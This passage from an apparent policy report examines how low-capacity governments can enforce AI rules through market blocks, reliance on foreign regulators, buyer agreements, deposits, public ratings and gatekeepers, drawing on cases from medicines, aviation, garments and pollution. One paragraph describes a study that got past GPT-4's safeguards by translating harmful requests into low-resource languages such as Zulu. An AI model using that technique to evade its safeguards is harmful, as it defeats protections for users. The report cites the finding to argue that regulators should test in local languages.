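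Blocking Grok and suspending Worldcoin are market-access sanctions, penalties that keep a product or company out of a market. A government can impose them without seizing assets or getting help from a foreign court. To block a website, it only has to give orders to local internet providers, which depend on it for their licences. This makes the last step of the enforcement chain fairly easy, though it is usually the hardest one against a foreign company.

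Market-access sanctions can also be much faster. The European Commission opened proceedings against X under its law on online platforms in December 2023 and imposed a €120 million fine two years later, which X is challenging in court. The Commission's case was harder to prove, however, because it had to investigate how X verified accounts and whether it gave researchers access to data, while Indonesian officials only had to look at the images. A ministry wouldn't have such easy evidence if a model unfairly rejected loan applicants.

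A block protects everyone in the country who doesn't evade it, whether or not the company changes its product. But it gives the company a reason to change only if the market is worth more than the change would cost. Suppose a developer earns $2 million a year in a country and would have to spend $10 million a year on better safeguards. If only that country blocks it, the developer will give up the market rather than pay for the safeguards. If six countries of that size block it together, the developer would lose $12 million a year, so the safeguards become worth paying for. The Philippines also blocked Grok within a week of Indonesia, though there is no sign that the three governments coordinated their blocks.

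A company that leaves a country also hurts the people who used its service. Many small Nigerian businesses sell through Facebook and Instagram, so Meta's threat to withdraw put pressure on the government too. A threat to withdraw an AI model that a country's hospitals depended on would do the same. Governments are therefore in a stronger position if they act before a product becomes essential, as Kenya did with Worldcoin.

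Blocking has almost no effect on an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. It also does little against the lender whose agent emptied 4,000 accounts, because the lender is a local company and the model's developer may have done nothing wrong. The equivalent sanction there would be to suspend the lender's permit, ideally only for automated withdrawals, so that customers could still borrow.

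### Censorship

A government can block a service quickly because it doesn't have to prove anything to a court first, which also makes blocking easy to abuse. In June 2021 Nigeria suspended Twitter two days after the company deleted a post by President Muhammadu Buhari. The ban worked quite well as a way to get Twitter to negotiate, and the government lifted it seven months later, saying the company had agreed to open a local office and pay taxes. In 2022 a West African regional court ruled that the ban had violated freedom of expression.

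Many governments have acquired powers to control false information. Abbas, Chesterman and Putra (2026), in *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, coded 409 laws, bills and policies on false information from 1995 to 2025. Of these, 59% provided for prison, 41% let officials demand the removal of content, and about a quarter let an official body decide what is true. Countries with less political freedom tended to have somewhat stronger powers, with a correlation of −0.35 between a country's freedom score and the strength of its laws.

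Courts sometimes block government attempts to police false information. In 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down rules that would have let an Indian government unit label claims about the government as false, and in 2025 Mongolia's constitutional court struck down a criminal ban on false information. But if a country needs market-access sanctions because its courts are slow, it can't count on those courts to stop a minister who misuses the sanctions.

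The Grok blocks were easier to defend than the Twitter ban because they targeted a specific harm and one chatbot rather than a whole social network. A statute could require similarly narrow orders by limiting emergency blocks to listed harms, such as sexual images of children. It could also make the ministry publish its reasons and make each block expire after 30 days unless a court renewed it. Court delays would then end a block instead of prolonging it. A minister could still issue a new order every month, but would have to do so publicly. Abbas and colleagues found that expiry dates were rare outside Covid-19 measures.

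### Strong powers and weak governments

Abbas and colleagues also tested whether effective governments give themselves stronger powers. They scored each measure from 0 to 20 according to how much it covers and what it lets officials do, with imprisonment counting most. These scores had almost no correlation (−0.03) with the World Bank's rating of government effectiveness.

The result suggests that legislators don't limit themselves to granting powers that officials can use well, because effective governments would then probably have higher scores. But an effective government may also choose milder laws because it has other ways to deal with the problem. The correlation doesn't show that strong laws go unenforced, since the scores measure what the law allows, not how often anyone uses it. It does mean that a long list of powers in an AI bill is poor evidence that a government can enforce it.

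Enforcement is hard to measure directly because governments that publish good records look more active, while a ministry that blocks websites by telephone leaves no record to count. Abbas and colleagues' most detailed cases come from places such as the European Union and Singapore, which had published 146 correction orders by July 2026.

The cases from Kenya, Nigeria, Indonesia and Malaysia have a similar bias. They became known abroad because they involved famous companies, and nobody has counted how many comparable complaints those governments ignored. They also provide little evidence about routine enforcement against local companies. In September 2023, for example, Kenya's data commissioner fined the operator of two lending apps nearly 3 million shillings (about $20,000) for misusing people's contact details. That case is closer to the AI lender's than anything involving Worldcoin, but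 it received much less attention abroad.

### Copied laws and copied institutions

Many AI bills outside Europe borrow from the EU AI Act, so earlier research on borrowed law is relevant. In 2003 Daniel Berkowitz, Katharina Pistor and Jean-François Richard compared 49 countries, some of which had developed their own legal systems while others had imported them. They measured how well each system worked using ratings of courts, corruption, the rule of law, and the security of contracts and property.

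Imported law worked about as well as home-grown law where the country had adapted it to local conditions or where people already knew its basic principles, and worse elsewhere. These conditions mattered more than whether the law came from England, France or Germany. The proposed explanation is that people have to understand a law and want to use it before judges and lawyers get enough cases to learn how to apply it. However, countries that had law forced on them by a colonial power differ from the others in many ways, so the comparison can't prove that the way they acquired their law caused the difference.

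The explanation also fits New York, which wrote its own hiring law. The city received two complaints in two years, so its officials had few cases to learn from. Kenya's data protection law borrows heavily from Europe's, but a local group understood it well enough to beat Worldcoin in court.

Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock study why governments copy institutions that then don't work. They call this isomorphic mimicry, after harmless snakes that have evolved to look like venomous ones. A ministry that sets up an AI office with the right name and organisation chart can satisfy donors and investors even if the office never inspects anyone, so it has little reason to do the harder work of inspection.

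Andrews and colleagues warn against giving a new institution too much to do too early. Twelve officials who have to review 1,000 impact assessments a year will probably start approving them unread, and companies will learn that nobody reads them. They recommend starting with a particular problem that local people care about, trying small solutions, and keeping what works. For AI, that might mean stopping lenders' agents from taking money without permission before trying to assess every high-risk system in the country.

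### Laws passed before the regulator is ready

A government might reasonably reply that a regulator can become competent only after it is set up. A law gives the office a budget and the legal right to demand documents, and staff learn by handling cases. Kenya passed its data protection law in November 2019 but had no data commissioner until a year later. In mid-2020 the law looked like a copy of Europe's with nobody to enforce it. Three years later the office was fining lenders and was involved in the Worldcoin case.

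Chowdhury and Das don't want poorer countries to wait either, because people are already being harmed. They object to laws that promise protection nobody can provide. Such laws may lead citizens to believe they are safe and investors to believe that a regulator exists.

Kenya's experience suggests that an early law can build capacity if it creates one office with work it can start immediately. This is some reason for patience with Rwanda and Ghana, but staff there can't gain experience until their offices open. It gives much less support to Bangladesh's plan, under which seven new bodies would compete for the few officials who understand AI, and each would handle fewer cases. A law could instead give the first office a single duty, such as investigating complaints about automated withdrawals, and add more duties only after the office has published decisions on, say, 50 cases.

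## Substitutes that rely on foreign regulators and buyers

A government that can't staff an AI office may still be able to rely on enforcement in other countries. Its regulator can accept a stronger regulator's findings, and its companies may behave better if foreign governments and buyers refuse to deal with unsafe companies. The medicine, airline and clothing industries have used these methods for years, and some of the results have been measured.

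### Medicines approved on foreign evidence

Under regulatory reliance, one country's regulator bases its decision on the assessment of another regulator it trusts. The World Health Organization (WHO) supports this through prequalification, in which its specialists review a manufacturer's data, inspect the factory and list the product if it passes. Since 2013, national regulators that join a "collaborative procedure" have been able to read the full assessment and inspection reports in return for promising to approve or reject the product within 90 days.

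Manufacturers cooperate because large donors use WHO's list of prequalified products to decide what to buy. An external assessment published by WHO (2019) estimated that prequalification gives manufacturers access to a market of about $3.5 billion. A company that fails prequalification loses its chance at those sales without anyone having to sue it.

Before the procedure began, registering a medicine in sub-Saharan Africa typically took one to two years. In 2017, 59 of the 123 registrations under the procedure took less than 90 days, but 41 took more than 120. One country decided on all 15 of its applications in time, and another never finished one within 120 days. More recently, Zambia approved lenacapavir, a new drug that prevents HIV infection, in 12 working days, according to WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026). That speed is probably not typical, because regulators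 had strong reasons to hurry with such a famous drug.

A regulator that relies on another's review needs fewer scientists, but its staff still have to process each application and make a decision. *Harmonization of medical products regulation* describes six East African regulators that review applications jointly. Of 15 products that went through the joint procedure, Tanzania registered all 15, Kenya 13, Uganda seven and Burundi one. Some manufacturers may not have sought registration in Burundi because its market is small. Having a formal mechanism for relying on other regulators doesn't explain the differences, since Zanzibar had one and registered one product, while Rwanda had none and registered nine.

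Prequalified medicines also seem to be of better quality. *Combating poor-quality anti-malarial medicines* cites a 2008 survey in which 3 of 83 prequalified medicines and 29 of 48 others failed quality tests. *Relationship between Prices and Quality of Essential Medicines from Different Manufacturers* reports that in Cameroon, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Nigeria, 21.1% of generics from countries without a stringent regulator were substandard, compared with 7.3% of medicines from manufacturers whose inspection reports WHO had published. The medicines from these manufacturers were also cheaper.

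Good manufacturers are probably more likely to apply, so these figures don't prove that inspections improved any factory. But a regulator can still use the list to decide which medicines to let in.

The list of prequalified products is short, however. None of the 260 samples in *Quality of Essential Medicines from Different Sources in Enugu and Anambra, Nigeria* was on it, because the programme covered only four of the 13 types of medicine in the study, and few brands of each. The programme concentrates on diseases that donors care about, such as HIV and malaria, so it wouldn't have helped with the cough syrups that killed children in The Gambia.

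### Accepting another country's model evaluations

Relying on other bodies' evaluations suits AI because few of the bodies that evaluate models can act on the results, as Schwab and colleagues found. A central bank, by contrast, can suspend a lender's permit but probably can't evaluate the lender's model.

The central bank could bar lenders from using an AI agent unless an approved foreign institute has tested that version of the underlying model and found it acceptable. An inspector would only have to check the version against a list. For an open-weight model, the inspector could check the file's digital fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters the weights.

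Accepting foreign evaluations would save a regulator a lot of money. If a thorough evaluation costs $400,000, a budget of $2 million pays for five. If the regulator instead spends $20,000 per model on local checks, the same budget covers 100 models.

The local checks matter because a foreign institute may overlook local risks, as with the bias test Dias describes, which left out caste. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu, and got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 1% in English. Newer models may do much better, but an institute that tested only in English couldn't tell.

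A regulator could sensibly accept foreign test results on dangers that are much the same everywhere, such as help with making a nerve agent, but repeat a sample of those tests in local languages. It would test local uses itself, such as how a lender's AI agent reads dates.

Updates are a bigger problem for AI than for medicines. Vaccine manufacturers told WHO's assessors that the collaborative procedure handled changes to approved products badly. WHO reports that in recent pilots, reliance cut the time for most approvals of such changes from several years to less than six months. That would still be too slow for AI models. An AI regulator would have to allow minor updates automatically and define "minor" in advance, perhaps as any change after which the model still passes a fixed set of tests.

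The country must also decide whom to trust. WHO evaluates medicines regulators and had listed 41 authorities by the end of 2025. No equivalent list exists for AI evaluators, so a small country would have to judge for itself whether, say, the British institute is competent and independent.

Trusted institutions can also get worse. WHO's department for regulation and prequalification lost 35 experienced staff in 2025 amid cuts in foreign aid. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, other countries' regulators had largely accepted the American approval, although the American regulator had left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. China grounded the aircraft in March 2019, two days before the United States did. A regulator that relies on others therefore needs the legal power to suspend a product on its own authority, and preferably a second evaluator to consult.

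A foreign government may also refuse to share its results. The collaborative procedure depends on manufacturers agreeing to let other regulators see confidential reports. One regulator told the assessors that these reports were more useful than the public versions. AI developers might not agree to such sharing, particularly if they expect officials to leak the reports.

### Airline blacklists and safety audits

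The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well governments supervise their airlines, but it can't ground an airline. The European Union can keep an airline out of its airspace, and since 2006 it has kept a single list of the airlines it bans.

Before European countries banned airlines jointly, each decided for itself which ones to ban. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EC) No 2111/2005* (2019) describes a foreign airline that some countries banned in 2005. It flew to the nearest airports in countries that still allowed it, and its passengers finished the journey by bus. The banning countries' own airlines then suffered retaliation. A joint ban stopped airlines from switching airports and made retaliation harder.

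The European Commission can propose a ban because of an airline's own failings, or because the airline's government can't or won't supervise it. In the second case, the Commission can ban every airline from that country. The evidence includes ICAO's audits, accident reports and inspections of aircraft that land in Europe. The airline has at least ten working days to reply in writing, and can ask for a hearing before a committee of member states. According to Travel Tomorrow, the list had 154 airlines in June 2026, and 126 of them came from 16 countries whose authorities had failed to supervise them properly.

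Europe's list of banned airlines adds a penalty to ICAO's audits. According to a report described by the Flight Safety Foundation (2010), Europe had typically banned the airlines of countries with very poor audit results.

It is harder to tell whether the list makes those countries safer. Mozambique, Kazakhstan and Zambia, which the Commission's evaluation studied, all improved enough to leave the list, but the evaluators chose them from countries that had already left. Kyrgyzstan's airlines came off the list in June 2026 in recognition of progress over 20 years, according to the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026).

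Indonesia and Nepal also suggest that a ban works slowly, if at all. The EU banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007. Seven years later, Indonesia still met only about 45% of ICAO's audit requirements. The figure reached about 80% in 2017, and the EU lifted its ban on the last Indonesian airlines in 2018. The EU banned Nepal's airlines in 2013. Ten years later they were still banned, and a single Nepali authority still both ran airports and regulated aviation.

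The Commission argues that the list works mainly as a threat, because countries under scrutiny tend to improve to avoid a ban. It has investigated many more cases than it has ended with bans, which fits this claim, but some of the airlines it didn't ban may have been safe all along. Flying also became safer in most of the world during this period, so improvement after a listing or an investigation isn't strong evidence that the list caused it.

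A European ban on Nepali airlines mainly protects Europeans, since Nepalis still board the same aircraft on domestic flights. Similarly, if foreign markets refused AI products from a badly regulated country, a local lender's customers would benefit only if the threat of losing those markets made their own government regulate better.

Governments can also use blacklists for politics or to protect their own companies. In a survey the Commission cites, 75% of Europeans trusted the EU to keep political and economic influence out of the list, but the survey didn't include people in the listed countries. The list includes 22 Russian airlines, which the EU began adding in 2022 because Russia had let them fly foreign-owned aircraft without valid safety certificates. That was a real safety problem, but it grew out of the sanctions over Ukraine, and a Russian passenger might reasonably doubt that the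 listing was separate from the sanctions.

### Certifying countries for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar system for AI, modelled partly on ICAO. A new International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies, based on whether each government's oversight of AI meets an agreed minimum. Participating countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

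A country might have to enforce these bans to keep its own certificate. International sanctions usually fail because governments have to agree to act, and each would rather leave it to the others. Under this rule, each government would have to punish violators by default and could avoid doing so only if governments acted together.

The organisation could monitor companies on behalf of governments that asked it to, which is the most useful part for a country with six inspectors. Such a country could then meet the standard without first hiring experts it can't find locally.

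The trade ban would be much harder to apply than an airline ban, because aircraft carry registration numbers and a customs officer can't see which model wrote the software in a washing machine. The largest developers are also in the United States and China. If either country failed certification, the others would have to block goods made with some of the world's most widely used AI, and few governments would do that. The most likely targets would be small countries, as with airline bans.

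Penalising a whole country also hurts its careful companies. Another of Trager and colleagues' models is the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that being put on its "grey list" reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Finance ministers notice a penalty that large, but most of the businesses that lose investment have not laundered any money.

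Trager and colleagues want countries without frontier developers to have seats on the organisation's board, partly to prevent political misuse. They also accept that the system may have to start with a small group. A small group could agree sooner, but losing access to its markets would be a weaker threat.

### Clothing buyers in Bangladesh

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed 1,134 people, most of them garment workers. Bangladesh had safety laws but enforced them badly. After the collapse, many foreign brands that bought clothes made in Bangladesh signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety with trade unions.

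*Sweat & Tears* (Kuttner 2013) sets out the terms. Independent inspectors would examine the factories and publish the results. The brands would help pay for repairs and would have to stop buying from factories that remained unsafe. If a brand broke its promises, the unions could take it to binding arbitration.

The arbitration clause let the unions bypass Bangladesh's courts and enforce an award in the brand's home country, where it had assets. In 2016 they brought cases against two brands in The Hague, and both settled. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs at its suppliers. By late 2018, according to the Accord's own figures, its factories had fixed about 90% of the hazards found in the first inspections. Workers and unions could challenge those figures because the inspection reports were public.

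Several American retailers refused to sign because of the unions' role and binding arbitration. They helped form a rival group, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, whose members could still cut off suppliers. The Alliance suspended 179 factories in about five years.

Local courts could still interfere. A factory owner whom the Accord had cut off sued in Bangladesh, and in 2018 the High Court ordered the Accord's office to close. After long negotiations, a local body in which factory owners share control took over the inspections in 2020. Foreign buyers could decide where to place orders, but they needed Bangladesh's permission to keep inspectors there.

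Buyers also had no power over factories that didn't supply them. The government was responsible for 1,549 factories outside the two schemes, and by mid-2017 only 210 of them had formed the safety committees that the law required, according to J-PAL.

### A randomised study of safety committees

In *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, Boudreau describes an experiment on those committees, which are made up of workers and managers. She worked with the Alliance and 84 of its suppliers, which employed nearly 92,000 people. She randomly chose 41 factories to have the law on committees enforced immediately, and the other 43 had it enforced later.

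The Alliance trained committee members for two days and had each committee write a plan for the meetings, risk assessments and other activities the law required. For six months, factories had to send evidence of each activity within days, and the Alliance checked it through calls and visits. A factory that repeatedly sent nothing risked suspension by all 29 buyers.

After about five months, compliance with the law was 0.22 standard deviations higher in the first group, and an index of safety conditions and awareness was 0.16 higher. A gain of 0.16 would move an average factory from the 50th to about the 56th percentile. At the 62 factories with usable clinic records, the share of workers seeking medical care fell by 15–16%. Recorded injuries rose slightly, probably because workers reported more minor ones. Boudreau found no harm to wages or employment.

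Nearly all the improvement came from factories that were already well managed. The badly managed ones didn't become safer, and their workers became less satisfied. About ten months after the start, the gain in compliance had lasted, but the difference in safety was no longer statistically significant.

The Alliance was already inspecting the buildings in both groups, so the study measures the effect of extra enforcement by buyers and doesn't show what would have happened without any buyers. It also left out factories that had no committee even on paper, and it was too small to measure an effect on deaths. The Alliance helped fund the research but couldn't block its publication.

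For AI, the result suggests that a threat from a foreign customer works best on companies that know how to comply. A lender with competent engineers might respond by testing its agent, while one that bought the agent from a contractor and has no engineers might only produce the paperwork.

### Local companies, buyers and foreign developers

In Bangladesh the foreign companies were the customers, whereas in AI they are more often the suppliers. The Accord's method therefore applies most directly to local companies that depend on foreign money, such as call centres with European clients or lenders with foreign investors. Investors could sign an agreement with consumer groups to stop funding any lender whose AI agent fails an independent test, and accept arbitration in their home countries if they break it. The lender with 4,000 customers may well have a foreign investor, even though it has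 no foreign buyer that could press it to protect those customers.

Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer argue in *Global AI Governance* that countries which only deploy foreign models have more power than people assume. The banks and clinics that use a model are inside the country, so it can enforce rules against them without foreign cooperation. They also expect many small companies to compete in selling AI applications, so no single company would be strong enough to resist the regulator. Companies that obey the rules would also want their competitors to obey them.

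This fits Glaeser and Shleifer's theory, in which small companies are less able to subvert a regulator. But some deployers are large, such as the company whose M-Pesa service dominates mobile payments in Kenya. A regulator may also never act against companies within its reach. Hacker and colleagues acknowledge that success depends on competent agencies and courts, which limits how far their argument applies to the weakest states.

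A regulator can also use local companies to influence the developer. Suppose a central bank lets lenders automate withdrawals only if their contract with the model's developer guarantees access to logs and notice of serious faults within 72 hours. The central bank has no power over the developer, but the developer can't sell to lenders unless it accepts these terms. To check compliance, an inspector only has to read the contract. But the developer might decide the market is too small, and lenders might then switch to an open-weight model without these guarantees.

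Governments could get better terms by buying together. UNICEF buys vaccines for many countries, and the average price it paid for a five-in-one childhood vaccine fell by nearly half, from about $3.60 a dose, as prequalified competitors entered the market. Buyers of AI can also choose between several developers for ordinary work such as transcribing clinic notes. But the vaccine buyers won lower prices for products that WHO had already checked. Governments bargaining over AI might prefer a discount to better safety terms. Hacker and colleagues are unsure whether building up buying power will work.

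A purchase contract is much easier to enforce than a fine because the government already holds the money. Suppose 12 governments together spend $60 million a year on a model for their clinics and hold back 10% until independent testers confirm that it works in their languages. If the developer disputes a failed test, it has to start arbitration, and the governments keep the $6 million during the case. A corrupt official could still release the money early, so a joint office should control it.

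### Whether European rules spread

Other countries would need less bargaining power if companies followed European rules everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this global adoption of European rules the Brussels effect. In 2023, for example, Apple switched its new iPhones worldwide to the charging port that Europe required.

Legal rights are much easier to limit to one market. Shortly before Europe's data protection law took effect in 2018, Facebook changed its terms so that the law would not cover about 1.5 billion users outside Europe who had been under its Irish company. An AI developer could limit its risk reports to Europe in the same way.

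Hacker and colleagues think smaller countries could gain influence through technical standards. The EU AI Act presumes that a company complies if it follows certain official standards, and standards bodies usually give each country's member one vote. A country may therefore achieve more in these bodies than by passing a law that foreign companies ignore. But it has to send engineers to years of meetings, and AI developers can afford to send many more people.

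A simpler rule would require any developer that sells in the country to send the local regulator every safety document it files with the EU's AI Office, within a week of filing. The regulator could notice that a document was missing even if it lacked the expertise to understand it. If developers feared leaks, the AI Office could confirm which documents it holds without releasing them, so the regulator would at least know what to ask for.

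## Substitutes that need less from courts and inspectors

Foreign regulators and buyers help only where they take an interest in the product. A government can also write its own rules so that enforcing them takes fewer judges and inspectors. For example, a machine can measure violations, or the regulator can hold a deposit to cover any future penalty.

### A pollution market with deposits

Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries*, tested a new emissions market with the state regulator in Surat, a city in Gujarat, the Indian state where auditors had invented pollution readings. The experiment ran from September 2019 to April 2021 and covered 318 plants, which burned mostly coal and most of which made textiles. Each plant had to install a monitor that continuously measured the soot and dust leaving its chimney. The researchers randomly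 assigned 162 plants to the market and kept the other 156 under the old rules, which relied on occasional visits.

In the market, a plant needed a permit for every kilogram it emitted. The regulator capped total emissions, gave plants 80% of the permits for free and auctioned the rest. Plants could then trade them. After each period of four to six weeks, a plant had one more week to buy any permits it lacked. The regulator would always sell extra permits for 100 rupees each, so no plant was forced to break the rule. A plant that still fell short owed 200 rupees for each missing permit.

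Plants had to pay a deposit when the market opened, which was 200,000 rupees (about $2,800) for most of them. The regulator took any fine out of the deposit, so it didn't have to sue for the money. The plant then had to top the deposit up.

Plants in the market held enough permits 99% of the time. Before the market began, only 66% of them met the old pollution limit. They also emitted 20–30% less than the comparison plants, and the researchers estimate that trading made any given cut in emissions 11% cheaper.

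In an earlier trial, installing the monitors had no effect on pollution, because under the old rules officials could punish a plant only on the basis of samples they had taken in person. In the market, the readings directly determined what a plant owed. If a monitor stopped reporting, the regulator filled the gap with an assumed figure, which got higher as more data went missing, so a plant lost money by switching its monitor off.

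The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the deposits. The market's cap turned out to be stricter than the old rules, which explains part of the fall in pollution. The plants also had pollution-control equipment already, so they could cut emissions cheaply by using it properly.

Greenstone and colleagues think compliance was high because the regulator punished violators immediately and by a fixed formula. In the first period, one plant was 472 permits short and paid its fine from its deposit. Another was 3,260 short and had never paid a deposit. The regulator closed it for two weeks, until it paid the deposit and a fine of 652,000 rupees. That fine was more than three times the usual deposit, so for serious violations the market still depended on the power to close a plant.

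Hindustan Times (2026) reports that some factories in India kept operating after the central pollution regulator ordered them to close for not installing continuous monitors.

Officials in Surat also had to correct the formula once, after the Covid-19 lockdown, when it assigned high emissions to plants that had been closed and sent no data. The regulator accepted the explanation and gave these plants extra permits. Without this adjustment, 37 plants would have broken the rule in that period, and overall compliance would have been 97%.

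*India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter* reports that Gujarat is setting up a second market in Ahmedabad and that neighbouring Maharashtra is developing one for sulphur dioxide. A sceptic quoted there thinks such markets may take years to make an appreciable difference in India.

### Why a deduction is easier than a fine

Suppose a central bank fines a lender $100,000 for running an unsafe AI agent, and the lender appeals. The appeal takes ten years, and the lender has an even chance of winning. The lender's cost of capital is 12% a year, and the court adds no interest to the fine.

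If the penalty is a fine, the lender keeps the money during the appeal. It has a 50% chance of paying $100,000 in ten years, which is worth about $32,000 today, so the expected cost is $16,000. If the central bank takes the money from a deposit, the lender loses $100,000 now and has a 50% chance of getting it back in ten years. The expected cost is $84,000, even though the court is just as slow. Moving its loans to a new company wouldn't help the lender, because the central bank already has the money.

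Many polluters in Gujarat appeal against penalties. PropNewsTime reports that 337 ceramics plants challenged 1.22 billion rupees in damages for using banned coal equipment, and that a tribunal upheld the penalty.

But delay hurts an innocent lender just as much. If the central bank wrongly deducted $100,000, the lender would be about $68,000 worse off even after winning its appeal. A corrupt official could extort a bribe by threatening such a deduction. Paying a commercial rate of interest on refunds would remove most of the loss, and the law could limit deductions to amounts that bank records confirm.

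### The deposit an AI lender would need

The deposit should cover the harm an agent can do before somebody stops it. The central bank could copy Surat's grace period and give lenders seven days to return any money their agents took by mistake. If a lender missed that deadline, the central bank would take twice the unreturned amount from the deposit, refund the customers and keep the rest. For the lender whose agent took an average of $60 from each of 4,000 customers, the deduction would be $480,000.

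Tying up $480,000 could cost the lender $57,600 a year at 12%, which a small company might not be able to afford. A limit on withdrawals would allow a much smaller deposit. If the agent can collect from at most 400 accounts a day, and complaints stop it within two days, it can wrongly empty at most 800 accounts. A deposit of $96,000 would be enough and cost at most $11,520 a year. The central bank would have to raise both the limit and the deposit as the lender grew.

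The lender could instead provide a bank guarantee, a bank's promise to pay if the lender doesn't. This ties up less cash, but somebody then has to make the bank pay.

The central bank could also copy the rule on missing data by treating every day without records as one on which the agent made the maximum number of mistakes. A lender would then gain nothing by hiding its logs. Better still, the central bank could take the figures from the customers' own banks.

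Deposits suit harm that a machine can count. A meter can count withdrawals, but it can't detect an unfair loan rejection or an answer that would help somebody make a nerve agent. No start-up could afford a deposit large enough to cover a catastrophe.

The regulator also needs clear legal authority to hold the money. Delhi's pollution regulator had demanded payments and bank guarantees from malls and housing complexes operating without permits. In 2010 a judge ruled that it lacked this power, and courts later ordered refunds. The Supreme Court of India reversed these rulings in 2025, in *Delhi Pollution Control Committee v. Lodhi Property Co. Ltd*. It allowed regulators to demand guarantees in advance but required rules setting out a fair procedure. A government that wants deposits from AI companies should put the power to demand them in the statute from the start.

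### Public ratings in Indonesia

A public rating can change a company's behaviour without a fine. In June 1995 Indonesia launched PROPER, a programme that gives each factory one of five colours and publishes the results. Gold and green mean that the factory exceeds the legal standards, blue that it meets them, red that it falls short, and black that it has made little or no effort to control its pollution. García, Afsah and Sterner (2008), in *What Kinds of Firms Are More Sensitive to Public Disclosure Programs*, note that the programme cost the regulator little and relied entirely on publicity.

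Compliance among companies in the pilot rose from 35% to 51% in less than two years, according to Development Asia's *Reducing Upstream Waste through Public Disclosure*. More than a quarter of the factories rated red or black in December 1995 had reached blue or green by September 1996.

Some of those factories might have improved anyway, so *Public Disclosure of Industrial Pollution* (García López, Sterner and Afsah, 2009) compared factories in the programme with a control group. It estimated that PROPER reduced two standard measures of water pollution by about 32%, with the strongest response from factories that had poor records.

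This is good evidence that publicity can work, but it is weaker than the evidence from Surat because the rated factories were not chosen at random. The study also measured pollution per litre of waste water, which a factory can lower by adding clean water. Surat's monitors measured the total weight of pollution, which dilution wouldn't have changed.

PROPER also depended on the government continuing to run it. García López and colleagues report that the program collapsed in 1998 during the Asian financial crisis. Indonesia revived it in 2002 and extended it to farming, mining, and oil and gas.

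Ratings are only as reliable as their data. A colour scheme based on the false readings from Gujarat's auditors would have wrongly reassured most of the dirty plants' neighbours.

A central bank could give each lender a colour rating based on the share of its automated withdrawals that were mistakes. If the bank already had the payment records, one or two officials could probably do this every quarter. It should publish the percentages as well as the colours, so that a journalist could notice if an official had sold a lender a better rating.

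Ratings also work only if the public can act on them. A lender with a red rating could lose many customers in a city with 20 competing lenders, and investors might also avoid it. But a borrower who needs money for food today may have only one lender to choose from. Ratings would be even less useful to people who did not choose the AI system that affects them, such as suspects the police identify with face recognition. They can only put pressure on the government, which is difficult where officials punish critics.

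### Reputation among traders

Merchants in medieval Europe often traded with strangers from distant cities, whom no single state could easily punish for cheating. In 1990 Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast published a model of how private judges who applied the merchants' own commercial law could have made this trade possible.

In the model, a merchant pays a small fee before a deal to ask the judge whether the other merchant has an unpaid judgment. Only merchants who made this check can bring a case if they are then cheated. The judge can award damages but can't seize anything. If the cheat doesn't pay, the judge records the unpaid judgment, and merchants who later check the record refuse to trust the cheat.

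A merchant who owes $800 will pay if losing future trade would cost more than $800. The judge keeps the records, so nobody else has to know every merchant's history. The judge could extort money by threatening to ruin an honest merchant's record, but in the model, the prospect of losing future fees can prevent this.

In the mid-1990s, the economists John McMillan and Christopher Woodruff surveyed private manufacturers in Vietnam, where few managers expected courts to enforce their contracts. Companies still sold goods on credit. They gave more credit to customers who would have struggled to find another supplier, and to those they had checked on or had dealt with for longer. Suppliers who belonged to a business network also gave more. When a customer didn't pay, suppliers often renegotiated instead of ending the relationship, so the punishment was milder than in the model.

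These are correlations from one country, and relying on reputation also has a drawback. McMillan, Woodruff and Simon Johnson later found that, in five post-communist countries, companies with more faith in the courts were more willing to try new suppliers. Where courts don't work, a lender may keep buying from a contractor it knows, even if a newcomer sells a safer AI agent.

Repeated dealing protects people whose future business the offender wants. If an agent collects too little from borrowers, the lender will complain to the contractor who built it and may buy the next one elsewhere. If the agent collects too much, the borrowers lose money, but the lender may be pleased, and the contractor has no reason to fear the borrowers because they never bought anything from it.

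The customers have some influence over the lender, since many will want to borrow again. But each accounts for very little of its income, and they may not know that thousands of others have the same complaint. People outside the market have no influence. A textile buyer will stop dealing with a plant in Surat that delivers bad cloth, but has no commercial reason to care whether the plant's neighbours breathe its soot.

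A lenders' association could keep a cheap register of contractors who sold faulty AI agents and refused to fix them. The register would help borrowers only if the association let a consumer group add complaints and members stopped buying from contractors with unresolved complaints. Members might not agree to this if they profited from the faults.

### App stores and payment companies

A government can rely on a gatekeeper, a company that can refuse offenders a service they need, instead of finding and punishing them itself. After Kenya's central bank began licensing digital lenders, Google announced in 2022 that lending apps in Kenya would need proof of a licence to stay in its app store. Google only had to check whether a lender had a licence, not judge whether it was safe. The requirement made unlicensed lenders much easier to stop, though people can still install apps from elsewhere.

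Payment companies may have even more power. In December 2020 Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on the pornography site Pornhub after the New York Times reported that it hosted videos of child abuse. Within days, and without a court order, the site had removed millions of videos from unverified users.

Ten years earlier, also without a court ruling, the same two companies had stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks after it published secret American diplomatic cables. A government could put similar pressure on payment companies to cut off an opposition newspaper, whose only remedy might be a lawsuit lasting ten years.

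For the AI lender, the most useful gatekeepers are the customers' banks and mobile payment companies. They can apply the limit of 400 withdrawals a day automatically, whatever model the lender uses, and could also pause collections if complaints suddenly rose. At $60 per account, the agent could take at most $24,000 on the first day. An inspector could check that the limit worked just by trying a 401st withdrawal.

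### Controls that AI companies already have

Cloud companies and AI developers can also restrict how customers use their models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 possible controls using documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon Web Services. Companies already sell services that include the basic technology for 15 of them, including account checks, usage records, rate limits, output filters and ways to suspend a customer.

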